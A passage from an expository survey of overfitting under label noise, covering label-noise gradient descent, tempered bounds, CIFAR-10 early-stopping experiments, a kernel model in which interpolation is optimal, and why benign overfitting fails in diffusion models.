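The strength of the signal in the data also matters, as in the linear case. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) studies a two-layer network on idealised data that mix a signal with noise. When the signal is weak, standard gradient descent tends to fit the noise, and the test error stays above a positive constant. Adding random label noise to the gradient updates suppresses this memorisation and lets the network learn the signal.

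*Deep lifts* (2026) studies deeper networks when an adversary can change a fraction ε of the labels by a bounded amount. Its upper bound on the error levels off at order Wε, up to logarithms, when the network's width W is much larger than that of the network that generated the labels. This fits the tempered pattern, but the bound does not prove that the error itself levels off.

### Measurements on trained networks

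Mallinar and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of their categories in 2022. They trained a wide residual network, a standard image classifier, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels, trained until the network fitted them, and measured the error on correctly labelled test images, averaged over three runs. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels and, as n grew, levelled off above zero.

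In these classification experiments, the error generally approached the share of training labels that were flipped, so flipping 10% of the labels led to an error of about 10%. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example has the same error. A three-layer network trained on up to 360,000 points from a sphere still made errors on new points when a small share of the training labels was wrong, even though every point had the same true label.

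Stopping training early avoided most of the harm from overfitting. On images of the house-number digits 0 and 1, networks stopped at an epoch chosen by cross-validation approached zero error as n grew, while fully trained networks did not. In a regression task with a constant target and noise variance 1, a four-layer network reached nearly the best possible error early on. Its test error began to rise once the training error fell below the noise level. These experiments used data sets of moderate size and almost no data augmentation, and the paper left open whether other tasks or networks might overfit benignly.

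A newer experiment complicates the case for early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with fixed random labels. They used about 1, 10 or 100 trained parameters per example, ran each setting about 30 times, and tested on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs. In small or shallow networks, and in models with fixed features, the test error eventually rose as the model fitted the cars. In the larger, deeper networks it hardly rose, and it was lowest after the network had fitted every random label. The pattern was the same when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars, and when training used augmentation and other common techniques.

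This does not make the large networks benign, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compare a network with itself at earlier times, at a fixed n, whereas benign overfitting means that its error approaches the best possible error as n grows. A network can be tempered and still gain nothing from stopping early. The two papers differ on whether large fully trained networks lose accuracy late in training. Their data, sample sizes and training schedules all differ, and neither paper isolates the cause.

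Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solve a kernel model in which interpolation is the best choice. A fraction ε of the labels are coin flips and the rest are the sign of a linear function of the raw input, and n grows in proportion to d_in. The kernel matrix then acts like

μ_1² XXᵀ/d_in + μ_*² I,

where the rows of X are the raw inputs. The first term comes from the linear part of the kernel and the second from its higher-order part, which again acts as a built-in ridge penalty. Let b = μ_*²/μ_1². The paper's error formulas imply that the best value is

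b = (1 − a²)/a², with a = (1 − ε)√(2/π),

where a is the correlation between a training label and the linear function. For ε = 0.2, this is about 1.45.

If b is below its best value, the built-in penalty is too weak, and stopping early helps by adding to it. If b is above its best value, the penalty is too strong. The test error then falls until the end of training, but a kernel with a smaller b would do better. At the best value, the fully trained interpolator has a lower test error than any earlier stopping time or any other kernel in the family would give. Its error still does not vanish, because n/d_in stays fixed. The model shows that such behaviour is possible, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training would give a deep network features with the right balance.

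### Diffusion models

Diffusion models use the same networks and optimisers as other deep learning, but overfitting affects them differently. Training adds random noise to the data at many levels, and the network learns to remove it. This amounts to estimating the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, at each noise level. The model generates new samples, such as images, by running the process backwards from pure noise. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) argues that in most practical settings such a model cannot both fit its training set closely and generalise.

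The training loss is smallest when the network reproduces the score of the noisy training set, but good generalisation requires the score of the noisy population. At low noise, the training-set score is a collection of narrow peaks around the training examples while the population score is smooth, so one function cannot be close to both. Farghly and colleagues prove that the training and population losses, measured as distances from these two scores, add up to at least half of a measure of how far apart the scores are, which grows without limit as the noise level goes to zero. The proof does not depend on the architecture.

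Both losses can be small only if the training set is so dense that its noisy version resembles the noisy population. In one standard weighting of the noise levels, this requires

n ≥ (8τ√d_in)^(−d'/2),

where τ is the standard deviation of the smallest noise level and d' is the intrinsic dimension of the data. If 8τ√d_in = 0.1 and d' = 30, n must be at least 10¹⁵. If there is no smallest noise level, no sample size is enough.

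The bound's constants weaken the claim about practice. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the bound exceeds a single example only if τ is below about 0.0023. The cut-offs that Farghly and colleagues describe as popular correspond to a τ of about 0.045 or 0.0045, so the bound excludes nothing there. For models with these cut-offs, the evidence comes from a linear analysis and from experiments.

Overparameterised linear regression has many exact fits, and the minimum-norm one puts no weight on directions in which the training inputs do not vary. By contrast, a linear diffusion model at a fixed noise level has a unique best fit, because the added noise makes its inputs vary in every direction, so there are no equally good fits to choose between by norm. In a direction where the training examples happen not to vary, the model treats the data as having no variance apart from the added noise.

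Suppose the true variance in a direction that the training data miss is 1 and the added noise has variance 0.01. The true score has slope −1/1.01, about −1, but the fitted slope is −1/0.01 = −100. The fitted slope gives a squared error of about 9,900, compared with about 1 for a slope of zero. In benign regression, by contrast, missing such a direction is harmless.

Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets, the usual networks for this task, to convergence on a subset of CIFAR-10. As they widened the network, the samples went from poor images to good new ones and then to copies of training images. The test error fell and then rose, with no second descent.

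The paper identifies two reasons why diffusion models generalise in practice. The first is that one network is usually trained on all noise levels, which prevents it from fitting the sharp peaks at the lowest levels. In the linear model, using the same weights at every level has the same effect as a ridge penalty at low noise. A U-Net trained over a range of noise levels fitted the training data less closely at the lowest level. Its test error at that level first fell and then rose as the range widened. The second reason is early stopping. The linear model takes a long time to fit the most harmful directions, so stopping soon enough keeps its test error bounded at low noise. When training stopped at the best time, the U-Nets' test error no longer grew with width.
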